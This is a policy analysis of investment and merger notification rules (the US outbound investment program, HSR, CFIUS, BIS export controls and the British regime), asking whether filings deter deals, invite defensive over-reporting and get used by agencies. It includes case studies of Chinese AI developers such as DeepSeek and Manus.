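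Companies have a good reason to draft deals to avoid reporting, since doing so lowers the chance of an investigation. An earlier manuscript, *Stealth Mergers* (2024), reports that in 2020 the agencies investigated about 8.4 percent of the deals that were no more than $50 million above the threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart find that after companies avoided reporting this way, share values, profit margins and product prices rose at both the buyers and their competitors, as one would expect if the deals had weakened competition.

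This research shows how companies price deals near a filing threshold, but it can't be used to estimate how many deals they would have abandoned if they had been forced to file.

*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) avoids the pricing problem by studying public targets, whose prices companies can't easily manipulate. Unreported mergers led to less research spending and fewer patents than reported ones, both at the buyers and at their competitors. So some small deals that officials never hear about may affect who develops new technology. The unreported deals were also smaller, though, which may explain part of the difference.

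### Would AI deals follow the same pattern?

Deals for AI companies are unusually easy to price below the reporting threshold. Suppose a technology company wants to buy a laboratory with ten researchers, one promising model and no revenue. It pays $125 million for the shares, just under the current threshold of $133.9 million, and promises the researchers another $60 million over three years if they stay. Pay for future work normally doesn't count toward the price of the shares. An official could compare the price of a shoe company with its sales or profits, but the laboratory has neither, and its value really does lie mostly in its people.

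The 40 percent figure could overstate deliberate avoidance in AI, because deferred and conditional pay are ordinary practice in the industry. The FTC found such terms in most small acquisitions by large technology companies, including many far below any filing threshold. A buyer with no wish to avoid a filing would write much the same contract as one who wanted to avoid it.

Companies can't price the largest AI deals low enough to avoid a filing, since a $17 billion deal can't plausibly be priced at $133 million. To avoid one, they have to change the kind of deal, for example by licensing the technology and hiring the staff.

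The OISP currently has no minimum deal price for notification, so investors can't avoid reporting an outbound deal by lowering its price. But it has a compute threshold, and only the developer knows the true figure. A Chinese company that wants American investment without a notification could tell investors that it trained its model with slightly less than 10^23 operations. Researchers could check whether unusually many reported compute figures fall just below the threshold, as Kepler, Naiker and Stewart did with prices, but the figures companies give investors aren't public.

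Investors also have less reason to avoid an outbound notice than a merger filing. A merger filing can lead to a lawsuit that stops the deal, while an investor who files an outbound notice mostly risks follow-up questions. A pure reporting rule would therefore probably cause less avoidance than the merger studies found. Those studies are a better guide to the British regime, where the government can block deals.

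### The boy who cried wolf

Firms can also report too much. The standard analysis, economist Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), is about banks. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and they face fines if they miss some. Officials can investigate only a small share of the reports.

In Takáts's model, a bank sees evidence about each transaction that the government can't check. If officials later find that an unreported transaction was criminal, they fine the bank, even if it had good reason to think the customer honest. The bank therefore reports a transaction whenever the fine it expects for not reporting exceeds the cost of reporting.

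In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which ten are criminal. It considers 20 very suspicious, and six of those are criminal. Another 80 look slightly odd, and three of those are criminal. The remaining 900 look normal but include one crime. Each report costs the bank $100, and officials have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a crime the bank failed to report.

With a fine of $10,000, the bank reports only the very suspicious transfers. A slightly odd one has a 3-in-80 chance of being criminal, so the expected fine for not reporting it is $37.50, less than the cost of a report. With a fine of $100,000, the expected fine rises to $375, and the bank reports slightly odd transfers too. With a fine of $1 million, even a normal transfer carries an expected fine of $111, so the bank reports everything.

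| Fine for a missed crime | Reports | Crimes among them | Crimes found if officials investigate 20 reports at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 9 | About 2 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 10 | 0.2, or one for every 100 investigations |

The highest fine produces the most reports but the least information, because a bank that reports every transfer doesn't show officials which ones it suspects. With no fine, though, the bank would have no reason to report transfers or even look for suspicious ones. Takáts concludes that governments should set moderate fines or charge a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $1,000 would stop the bank from reporting normal transfers even when the fine was $1 million.

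Takáts thought the American record fit his model. After the September 2001 attacks, the government increased fines and banks reported many more transactions, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. The number of reports has kept growing, to about 4.6 million in fiscal 2023. The cost is still uncertain, and the Treasury Department's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026) announces a survey of what firms spend on complying.

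### Are investors crying wolf?

The Treasury receives about 57 notices a year, although it had prepared for as many as 318. Even the unadjusted PitchBook figure was 106 a year. American investment in China has since fallen, and some of the PitchBook deals would have been outside the rule anyway. But if investors were filing defensively, notices would outnumber the deals that the rule covers, and the total doesn't suggest that. If the program has a problem, it is more likely to be unreported deals than unnecessary notices.

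One reason is that investors report themselves, while banks report their customers. A bank risks little by reporting an innocent customer, because the law keeps the report secret and protects the bank from being sued. An investor who reports a borderline deal may draw attention to it, and officials may decide that the law banned the investment. The form also requires the investor to explain why the rule covers the deal, which is awkward if the investor thinks it probably doesn't.

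The penalties have also been too uncertain to deter many investors. The Treasury had announced no fines before October 2026. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a deal requires a notice and a 10 percent chance that the Treasury would find the deal. If the fine were $200,000, as in Amidi's case, the expected fine would be $10,000. The Treasury estimates that preparing the form alone costs at least $11,050, so an investor who compared only these two amounts would not file. A fund with a reputation to protect would probably file anyway.

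A stricter program could change this. The American executives abroad who would have to file under the October 2026 proposal might report every borderline deal, because a person who has to pay the fine is likely to be more cautious than a company. Rhodium Group expects the requirement to complicate how executives recuse themselves from such decisions.

Britain is closer to the conditions in Takáts's model, because voiding the purchase is a severe penalty and the form is free. The rise in British notices and the fall in the share that officials call in are consistent with defensive filing, but also with a busier market and with buyers slowly learning about the law. Most of the fall in the share came in a single year, when the number of notices hardly grew, which counts against the simple explanation that extra defensive notices lowered the share.

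The HSR system already charges a filing fee, as Takáts recommends. The fee is at least $35,000, so no company files about a merger just to be safe. A fee that size would be absurd for an outbound investment of $92,478, and a nominal fee would hardly deter precautionary filings, because the investor already spends far more on lawyers.

### Does a duty to report stop deals?

Few companies would abandon a merger over the cost of reporting it, even on the longer merger form. With that form, two filings and the fee cost about $158,000, or 0.12 percent of the smallest deal that can require a filing. American Action Forum called the form a tax that would delay deals and deter companies from merging, but companies reported roughly a fifth more deals in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, although the form was mandatory for more than five months of fiscal 2026. Strong markets may have hidden some deterrence.

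Wollmann's results also suggest that companies fear the investigation more than the form. Congress exempted all small mergers from the same paperwork in 2001, but the rise he reports was in mergers between competitors, which had the most to fear from antitrust officials. The annual survey of American investment abroad takes about as long as an outbound notice, and companies must complete it every year they qualify. Yet there seems to be no evidence that it discourages investment abroad, probably because officials use the answers for statistics.

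It is hard to measure how much the reporting requirement deterred American investment in China, because investment fell sharply before the requirement took effect. American venture investment there dropped from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters reported in August 2023. That was before President Biden signed his order and more than two years before anyone had to file. China's crackdown on its technology companies and its slower economy probably mattered more than the prospect of a reporting requirement, which Congress was already debating.

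Some investors reorganized instead of leaving. In June 2023 the American venture firm Sequoia announced that it would separate from its Chinese business, which became an independent firm called HongShan. GGV Capital, another venture firm with offices in both countries, announced a similar split that September. Sequoia made its decision before the order and gave practical reasons, such as confusion over the shared brand and conflicts between the companies it backed. But a Chinese firm that no American controls can generally invest in an AI start-up without anyone filing a notice in Washington.

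Researchers can't separate the effect of reporting from the effect of a ban under the OISP, because investors in Chinese AI have faced both since it began. The October 2026 proposal would make this easier by banning investment in AI developers while keeping some chip companies on the notice list. Researchers could then see whether American investment in those chip companies held up when investors only had to report.

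## Do agencies use what firms report?

Filing requirements are worth their cost only if agencies read the filings. In June 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Analysis of Data for Exports Regulated by the Department of Commerce* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not comprehensively analyzed its data on what companies actually exported. In May 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* described BIS specialists manually searching millions of shipping records for the few that deserved a closer look.

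An agency can use a notice in four ways. It can open a case about the deal, change a rule in response to what notices show, write an analysis for decision-makers or the public, or pass the notice to another agency or an ally. Cases are the easiest to count, so agencies publish the most about them. Analysis and sharing matter more for early warning, because officials want to spot rising companies, and the investors in those companies have usually done nothing wrong.

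| Regime | Cases | Rules | Analysis | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OISP | None known to have begun with a notice | Perhaps the proposed $50,000 floor | Reports to the president, none public; first report to Congress due June 2027 | Allowed; no public example |
| HSR filings | 189 preliminary investigations in fiscal 2025 | The longer form of 2025, which a court threw out | Yearly totals by price | Mostly between the two antitrust agencies |
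| CFIUS | Every filing | Mandatory filing rule, revised in 2020 | Yearly report to Congress | Among member agencies; allowed with allies |
| Britain | 54 notified deals called in, year to March 2026 | Proposed new definition of AI | Yearly report and one count of AI notices | Allowed; no public example |
| BIS licenses | Every application | No clear example | Little trend analysis, according to auditors | Defense, Energy and State review applications |

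### Cases

When a firm needs the government's permission, the agency automatically opens a case. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, CFIUS reviews every filing, and in 2025 it cleared 67 percent of deals at the first stage, which lasts 30 days for a short declaration and 45 for a full notice.

Some of these cases last for years. Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025* reports that the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025 and made 40 site visits during the year. For example, a foreign investor might have promised to deny its parent company access to an American firm's designs, and officials can check that it has done so. A filing that leads to such an agreement lets the government keep monitoring a company, while an OISP notice describes the company only once.

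No public case under the OISP began with a notice. In the Amidi case, the investor never filed one. Notices could still help officials find unreported deals. The form asks about co-investors, so if two American funds join the same round and only one files, officials can learn about the other from the notice. This check would take almost no effort, and the Treasury may already do it without the public knowing, because it doesn't announce every inquiry that ends without a penalty.

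### Rules

Britain's proposal to stop collecting AI notices about companies that only license the technology is the clearest example of a government changing course because of the notices it received.

CFIUS also seems to have learned from the filings it collected. In 2018 it began a pilot program that made filing mandatory for some critical-technology deals in 27 industries. After almost two years of these filings, the Treasury dropped the list of industries and tied the filing requirement to export controls.

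The OISP was supposed to work the same way, with officials asking for information first and deciding on bans later. But the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act* attributes the October 2026 changes to direction from Congress. The proposal's account of the program so far gives the number of notices and the kinds of investors who filed them, but not what officials learned about Chinese companies. Rhodium Group sees the proposal as a result of the technology contest with China, which it expects to limit President Trump's willingness to trade concessions.

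The notices may have influenced one smaller change, the exemption for investments of $50,000 or less, because they showed that individuals were filing as well as large institutions. But investors or Congress could have suggested the exemption without seeing any notices.

The proposed ban on AI investments is harder to interpret. Officials may have proposed it because they read the AI notices and disliked the deals, or because they learned too little from the notices to keep requiring them. A government considering copying the American notice tier would want to know which reason it was.

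### Reports to the president and Congress

Under President Biden's 2023 order, the Treasury had to consult the Commerce Department on its yearly report to the president, and the first report was due around the start of 2026. No such report is public, and it isn't clear whether the practice continued after the change of administration.

The COINS Act imposes a more detailed duty. Its text, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the Treasury to list every notice from the preceding year, with basic information on each party and why the deal needed one. The Treasury must also break the notices down by technology, type of deal and country, discuss trends, and assess the notices' overall impact. It must recommend whether to change the program and whether the United States should invest more in making these technologies itself.

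The list of parties is the most valuable part for early warning. Committee staff could mark the Chinese companies they had never heard of, then look at the list again two years later. Outsiders may not be able to do this because, although the main report must be unclassified, the act lets the Treasury protect confidential information and put some material in a classified annex.

The first report is due by June 18, 2027. If the Treasury files it that day, the year it has to cover will begin in June 2026, more than 17 months after the program started. At the average rate so far, investors would have filed more than 80 notices before then, and the act doesn't require the Treasury to list any of them. The Treasury could still include them, and Congress has good reason to ask. If the final rule, due by March 2027, bans AI investments, the first report may cover less than a year of AI notices,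 and later ones may cover almost none.

By December 18, 2026, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries or their deputies must each testify to three congressional committees about the security threats from American investment in countries of concern. They must testify again every year for the next five years.

The act also lets the Treasury use credible information from other countries and from private groups that monitor Chinese technology. An analyst could compare a notice's description of a company with what a research group in Taipei or Berlin knows about the company's engineers, which could make the notices much more useful. The Treasury can also publish a database of Chinese companies that the program covers. If one fund reported a company, the Treasury could list it to warn every other American investor, although the company might then guess who had filed.

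### Who may see a filing

Congress can ask to see all of these filings. The rules for other agencies and for allies differ a lot.

| Filing | Other US agencies | Allied governments |
|---|---|---|
| OISP notice | Yes, if important for national security analysis or action | Yes, on the same condition |
| CFIUS filing | Yes, for national security, if the committee's chair authorizes it | Yes, on the same condition |
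| BIS license application | Defense, Energy and State review applications; others can get information for enforcement | If the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest |
| HSR filing | Normally only if the companies consent | Only if the companies consent |

The outbound rule, section 850.801 of the Treasury's regulations, closely resembles the CFIUS law. Under it, the Treasury could send a notice about a Shenzhen chip company to the Pentagon, or to the Dutch government if a Dutch fund was also investing. Britain's National Security and Investment Act also lets officials share information with public authorities at home and abroad for purposes that include national security.

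CFIUS regularly works with allied screening agencies, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes, but there is no public count of the cases they have shared. According to Skadden, the COINS Act encourages American agencies to coordinate with allies and help them build similar outbound programs. If more allies built such programs, the notices would be more useful to each government, because a Chinese start-up often raises money from investors in several countries at once.

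Congress protected merger filings much more strictly, because a leaked merger plan can move share prices and help competitors. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act forbids officials to make a filing public except in a legal proceeding. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the law barred the FTC from showing filings even to state attorneys general. In 2025 Washington State and Colorado began requiring some companies to send them a copy of the federal form directly.

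Strict secrecy gives a company less reason to write its board papers with other readers in mind, because it knows they will stay with two antitrust agencies. An investor who expects a notice to reach foreign governments may describe the Chinese company as vaguely as the form allows. Rules that let agencies share notices more widely may therefore make them slightly less informative, though nobody seems to have measured this.

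### Who could combine them

No agency can freely combine all four sets of filings. The Treasury already holds two, the outbound reports and the CFIUS filings. Its Office of Investment Security administers the OISP, and HSF Kramer describes Chris Pilkerton, the assistant secretary for investment security, as the head of CFIUS. The Commerce Department could assemble three, because it receives the export filings, sits on CFIUS, and has to be consulted on the outbound reports. The Justice Department sits on CFIUS and receives merger filings, but it would have to be careful about using them for anything except antitrust.

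A robotics company in Hangzhou might appear in an outbound investment notice in March, in a cloud provider's list of remote users in July, and in a CFIUS filing the next January, when it tries to buy a small American sensor firm. None of these records is alarming, and a different team would handle each. An analyst with all three could see that, within a year, the company had raised American money, rented American chips and tried to buy American technology.

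The practical obstacle is matching names, because a Chinese company may have several English names and a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Every company registered in mainland China has an 18-character identification code, and matching would be much easier if every form asked for it.

Combining the filings would also create a valuable target for foreign spies. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) faults incident response at the agency that would contribute the most data. A sensible compromise might be to share only names and dates, and let an analyst request the full filing when a company appears more than once.

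### What auditors found at BIS

BIS has had trouble combining even the data it already has. Its specialists choose which foreign buyers to inspect by looking through shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports. For the May 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who had selected inspections related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months and another went back five years. None wrote a risk assessment. Most didn't mention the agency's written targeting priorities when they described their methods, and one didn't know them.

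Their computer system, which BIS had designed to track investigations, made the work harder because it could not merge data from several sources or suggest shipments to inspect. A senior official compared the search to "finding a needle in a haystack". New specialists who lacked clearance for some export databases worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

Record-keeping was also poor. For 111 of the 157 inspections the auditors examined, the system lacked shipping documents or other evidence. For seven, the specialists could not find any supporting documents, not even the inspector's own report. When inspectors couldn't verify a buyer, specialists were supposed to put it on a watch list within days, so that officials would check its next application more closely. In 23 of 94 such cases the listing took more than a year, and in 15 the buyer still hadn't been listed.

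BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations. It rejected a study of what automated tools would cost because it was already working on such tools, subject to funding. It also refused to set a target for inspecting risky shipments because staff might rush to meet it. BIS fairly objected to the auditors' point that it inspects fewer than 1 percent of exports, since most exports, such as farm products, are outside its control or pose little risk.

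BIS also noted that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related inspections ended with an unfavorable or unverified result, which it took as proof that inspections work. This shows that specialists find problems, but BIS would have to inspect some shipments at random and compare the results to show that specialists choose well which shipments to inspect.

The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), reviewed 642 inspections of goods that had already reached China or Hong Kong. Companies made about 9.3 million exports there from fiscal 2020 through 2024, so the bureau inspected roughly one in 14,600.

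Of those 642 inspections, 99 were still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, and managers learned this only from the auditors. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million, less than the price of six AI servers with eight chips each, and the public version of the audit redacts what they were. Most of the other 76 inspections had been done, but nobody had submitted the results for approval. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had left 13 Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results off its watch list and had not opened an investigation in five cases that required one. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations and corrected the 13 cases.

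These cases are few, but an early-warning system depends on people recording what they learn about a company in a place where the next official will look. BIS had already paid for the inspections, but the information wasn't useful because this step was missed.

The auditors were more positive about licensing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* summarizes an inspector general's report that found licensing officers did adequate work during the approval process, but that BIS had not minimized the risk of controlled technology being released to China without permission.

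### Sharing in practice

The law lets the Defense, Energy and State departments review export license applications, but their officials don't always see the reports BIS keeps on foreign buyers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) explains that BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, sends them to the other departments through a classified one, and keeps its reports on foreign buyers' reliability on a separate classified website. Only a few people at Defense and Energy could open that website. Energy officials said they didn't always know that a report on a buyer existed.

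As a workaround, some reviewers recommended denying an application in order to start the formal dispute process, in which everyone gets more information. This wastes time and makes the record misleading, because some of the denials are really requests for documents.

Defense officials also told GAO about seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions the agencies had agreed on. BIS said it had removed conditions from five of the seven because those conditions repeated what the exporter had already promised or didn't apply to the deal. The Defense officials found the changes while searching old licenses for precedents, so at least one department does go back to old filings.

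Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, on staffing, access to information, consultation and written guidance. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open.

### Money and staff

BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, of which 52 were vacant. Most of the new positions went to an office that examines foreign technology in American communications and computing. The part of BIS that handles licenses had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose from 24,782 in fiscal 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. Applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174.

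Staff abroad are even scarcer. A Senate committee found that BIS had 11 export control officers worldwide and too few China experts and Chinese speakers, Fortune (2024) reported. Congress has since provided money for more officers. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told lawmakers that new funding would pay for "more agents, more analysts, more overseas export control officers", according to Lokmat Times.

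New software could help more than new staff. BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernizing its systems. A House bill described by Congress Docket would have BIS replace its main systems by 2030, combine them with trade data and buy commercial data, if Congress provides the money. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) suggests that modern tools, including AI, would help BIS follow goods that pass through other countries. Such tools are also well suited to matching company names across millions of records, which eight people with spreadsheets can't do.

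The outbound program has a different problem, which is uncertain funding. The COINS Act authorized up to $150 million for it. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) describes this as the amount for each of two years. By comparison, CFIUS had about $45 million in fiscal 2025, including the fees it collects. An authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money separately. Skadden reported in January 2026 that the administration had asked for less than $10 million and permission to hire seven people. There seems to be no public figure for what the program received.

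The seven new employees are more than enough to read the notices, since at 57 notices a year each would have about eight. They will presumably spend most of their time finding unreported deals, answering investors' questions and writing the new rule, but they can't plausibly be too busy to study the notices.

CFIUS had enough money in 2025 but sometimes couldn't spend it. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, says that three lapses in government funding stopped the committee's deadlines for more than 120 days. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) cautions that the year's statistics therefore don't fully show how long deals had to wait. An early-warning system needs someone to read filings during funding lapses too.

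The antitrust agencies have the most money, with about $426 million for the FTC and about $233 million for the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in fiscal 2024, though much of the FTC's budget pays for consumer protection. Their staff read every merger filing within a few weeks because the law gives them a deadline, but no comparable deadline applies to outbound investment notices.

### Secret analysis, or none

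If agencies use the notices for early warning, much of that use would never become public. An intelligence analyst might read a notice, look up the company and write a classified paper that changes how the Pentagon thinks about Chinese robotics. The Treasury could not announce this without alerting the company that it was being watched. So the lack of published analysis is weak evidence that no analysis exists, especially for the OISP, which is less than two years old.

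Auditors are the best check on whether agencies use what firms report, because they can see restricted records and publish their findings. They have audited BIS repeatedly and found mostly unfinished work. Intelligence agencies may be doing better analysis with BIS's data, in ways that Commerce's auditors would not see. No one seems to have published an audit of the outbound program.

The congressional committees could ask the Treasury how many of the Chinese companies in the first 100 notices officials had never heard of before the notice arrived. The Treasury could answer without naming anyone.

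## Would deal notices have flagged the AI developers that mattered?

The Treasury hasn't said how many Chinese companies it first heard of through a notice. Outsiders can still test the outbound investment rule (OISP) by picking Chinese developers that are now clearly important, finding out who funded them, and working out whether any American would have had to file a notice.

The table covers six large-model developers, the agent company Manus, and Unitree, which makes robot dogs and humanoid robots. (Noematrix, the robotics company in the Amidi case, is too young to judge.) The funding details come from company announcements and press reports, which can miss small investors. The last column is inferred, because outsiders can't see the notices.

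| Developer | Main funders | American investor | First widely noticed release | Notice under the 2025 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | None known | R1 model, January 2025 | No |
| Moonshot | Alibaba, Tencent, venture funds | Sequoia's Chinese arm, 2023 | Kimi chatbot, October 2023 | No, the deal came too early |
| Zhipu | State funds, Alibaba, Tencent | Sequoia's Chinese arm, 2023 | ChatGLM, March 2023 | No, the deal came too early |
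| MiniMax | Alibaba, Tencent, the game maker miHoYo | None known | Hailuo video generator, 2024 | No |
| StepFun | Shanghai state funds, Tencent | None known | Step-2 model, 2024 | No |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Alibaba | Holders of Alibaba's listed shares | First open Qwen models, August 2023 | No, listed shares are exempt |
| Manus | Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan, Benchmark | Benchmark, April 2025 | Manus agent, March 2025 | Disputed |
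| Unitree | Chinese venture funds and technology companies | Sequoia's Chinese arm, about 2020 | Go1 robot dog, 2021 | No, the deal came too early |

The rule therefore covers either none of the eight developers or only Manus, depending on how one reads it. Even if it covers Manus, the notice would have come after the company's launch. Manus launched its agent on March 6, 2025, and the press reported Benchmark's investment on April 25. If the deal closed that day, the notice was due by May 25, about eleven weeks after the launch made the company famous.

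### A more generous test

This test is harsh because the rule took effect after most of the eight were already well known. A more generous test assumes that the rule had been in force since 2015 and that every investor had complied. It also assumes that Sequoia's Chinese arm counted as American-controlled until it became the independent firm HongShan. That last assumption is debatable because the arm's Chinese partners largely chose their own investments.

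Moonshot's founders started the company in the spring of 2023, raised money within months and released Kimi that October. Its investors knew that it planned to train a large language model, so a notice might have reached the Treasury about three months before the company drew public attention. For Unitree, the notice might have come about a year ahead. Zhipu trained a 130-billion-parameter model in 2022 using roughly 3.5 × 10^23 operations, which is above the notice threshold. But Sequoia's Chinese arm seems to have invested only after ChatGLM came out, so that notice would have been late, as would the one for Manus.

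| Version of the rule | Developers reported | Reported before the public noticed |
|---|---|---|
| As it was, from January 2025 | 0 or 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Same rule since 2015, everybody files | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Investors of every nationality report every AI deal since 2015 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No government could enforce the version in the last row, but it shows the most that any rule about outside investment could have found. Even that rule would have missed DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, arguably the two most influential developers on the list, because each was funded from within its own corporate group. It would have produced a notice about Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, but the notice would have described a start-up that made a browser assistant.

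The result also depends on which companies are considered, because an earlier generation of Chinese AI companies raised far more American money. SenseTime, which sells facial recognition, took investments from Qualcomm in 2017 and Silver Lake in 2018, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in October 2019. Notices about those deals would have arrived one to two years before the listing. No rule like the OISP existed in about 2017, when it would have worked best.

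### DeepSeek: no investors to report

Liang Wenfeng made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades by computer, and started DeepSeek as an offshoot in July 2023. According to *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026), the company relied entirely on Liang's own wealth until 2026, so there was no outside investment to report before then. High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States began requiring licenses for them in 2022. The purchase that did most to make DeepSeek possible therefore produced no license application.

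DeepSeek said it used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model R1 is built on. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. If they ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is within the OISP's notice tier. An American who bought DeepSeek shares in January 2025 would have had to file a notice, but Liang wasn't selling any shares.

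R1's release that month set off a selloff that briefly cut Nvidia's market value by 15 percent (SiliconANGLE, 2026). DeepSeek first took outside money almost 17 months later, in June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang himself. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up. Only a state-backed AI fund could invest directly and keep its voting rights.

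The best official confirmation of DeepSeek's funding round came from Anhui Korrun, a suitcase maker listed in China. A Korrun subsidiary had invested in DeepSeek through a private-equity fund. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that Korrun's disclosure gave the size of the round and DeepSeek's valuation, which was more than 350 billion yuan.

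A second round followed quickly, despite a pause in July reported by Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. By the end of October nearly 30 investors had put in 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, 41.9 percent of the money came from technology companies, 27 percent from state capital and 26.5 percent from venture funds.

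DeepSeek has now taken outside capital, but the investors named so far are Chinese. They include Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and IDG Capital, a Chinese firm that grew out of an American publisher's venture business. American institutions may hold stakes in some of the venture funds, but they would probably rely on the exception for passive fund investors. Even if every investor in the world had been required to report, the Treasury would have learned of DeepSeek's funding only after the industry had spent more than a year studying its models.

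### Manus: an American investor and no notice

Manus, by contrast, had a famous American investor and made its deal soon after the rule took effect. Its agent can browse websites, analyze data and build simple apps on its own. In April 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm and an early investor in eBay and Uber, led a $75 million round that valued the company at about $500 million.

Benchmark did not file. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reports that several large American law firms had told it that no notice was due, for two reasons:

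- Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models. It used Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, fine-tuned some of them, and trained none from scratch.
- Manus was not technically Chinese. Its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, and its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China.

The argument that the rule does not cover wrappers looks strong on the rule's text, because a general-purpose assistant that runs on somebody else's model can fall outside all the AI tests that the law firm Pillsbury sets out. The argument that Manus was not Chinese is weaker, because a Cayman company with Chinese majority owners still counts as Chinese, and Manus's founders and earlier backers probably owned well over half.

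The Treasury found out anyway, because people criticized the deal publicly on X. The critics included other venture investors and, according to Çıtak (2026), Senator John Cornyn, who sponsored the 2023 notification amendment. By May 9 the Treasury had asked Benchmark to say whether the rule covered the investment and, if not, why not. That was two weeks after the press reported the deal and about two weeks before a notice would have been due.

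According to Foreign Investment Watch's *Outbound enforcement has started; Treasury contacting U.S. investors* (2025), officials were asking venture and private-equity firms other than Benchmark whether and how they had considered the rule before investing. Laura Black, a lawyer at White & Case who used to work at CFIUS, confirmed that the Treasury was also sending questions about notices that investors had filed. This is good evidence that the Treasury reads the notices, at least to check that they are complete.

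The Treasury has announced no penalty in the Manus case. Semafor's article argued that Benchmark's failure to notify showed a problem with the process. The problem seems to lie more in the definition, because officials chose a compute threshold to find companies that train models, but Manus became important by making other companies' models more useful.

Neither of Benchmark's arguments would hold under the October 2026 proposal, which covers agent software and, as Rhodium Group notes, any company whose management a Chinese citizen can direct. But the proposal would ban the deal, so there would still be no notice.

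### Beijing's turn

By July 2025 Manus had moved its team to Singapore, and it treated employees who stayed in China as having resigned, according to a timeline in Caixin (2026). In December it passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The purchase probably needed no outbound notice either, because the OISP exempts deals that completely buy out a company's Chinese owners.

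On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's acquisition of Manus. On April 27, China's foreign investment security review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to unwind it. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI. He thinks the authorities gave more weight to where the founders, engineers and technology came from than to Manus's Singapore address.

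Three of the original backers, Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, then bought the company back for $2 billion. Benchmark did not take part, according to *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (毕, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. By then Manus's annual revenue rate had reached $400 million to $500 million. It has operated independently again since September 1, with its founders in charge (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026).

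| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Manus launches its agent |
| April 2025 | Benchmark leads a $75 million round |
| May 2025 | The press reports the Treasury's inquiry |
| July 2025 | The team has moved to Singapore |
| December 2025 | Meta agrees to buy Manus |
| April 27, 2026 | China prohibits the purchase |
| September 1, 2026 | Manus is independent again |

China also acted on deals that hadn't happened yet. In late April its economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government clearance, according to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). New regulations on Chinese investment abroad extend supervision to individual residents as well as companies, according to the Hong Kong law firm Charltons. If an American fund wants to join Moonshot's next round, the Chinese government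 will probably learn of it before the US government does.

### American money, then and now

The Georgetown count of American investment in Chinese AI companies also shows how much a notice rule could have covered when such investment was more common. The 401 American deals from 2015 through 2021 were 17 percent of the 2,299 deals in Chinese AI companies that its researchers found in the commercial database Crunchbase. The American deals went to 251 companies, and 91 percent were at the venture stage, when early warning is most useful. They brought in $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised, but the $40.2 billion includes money from Chinese and other co-investors.

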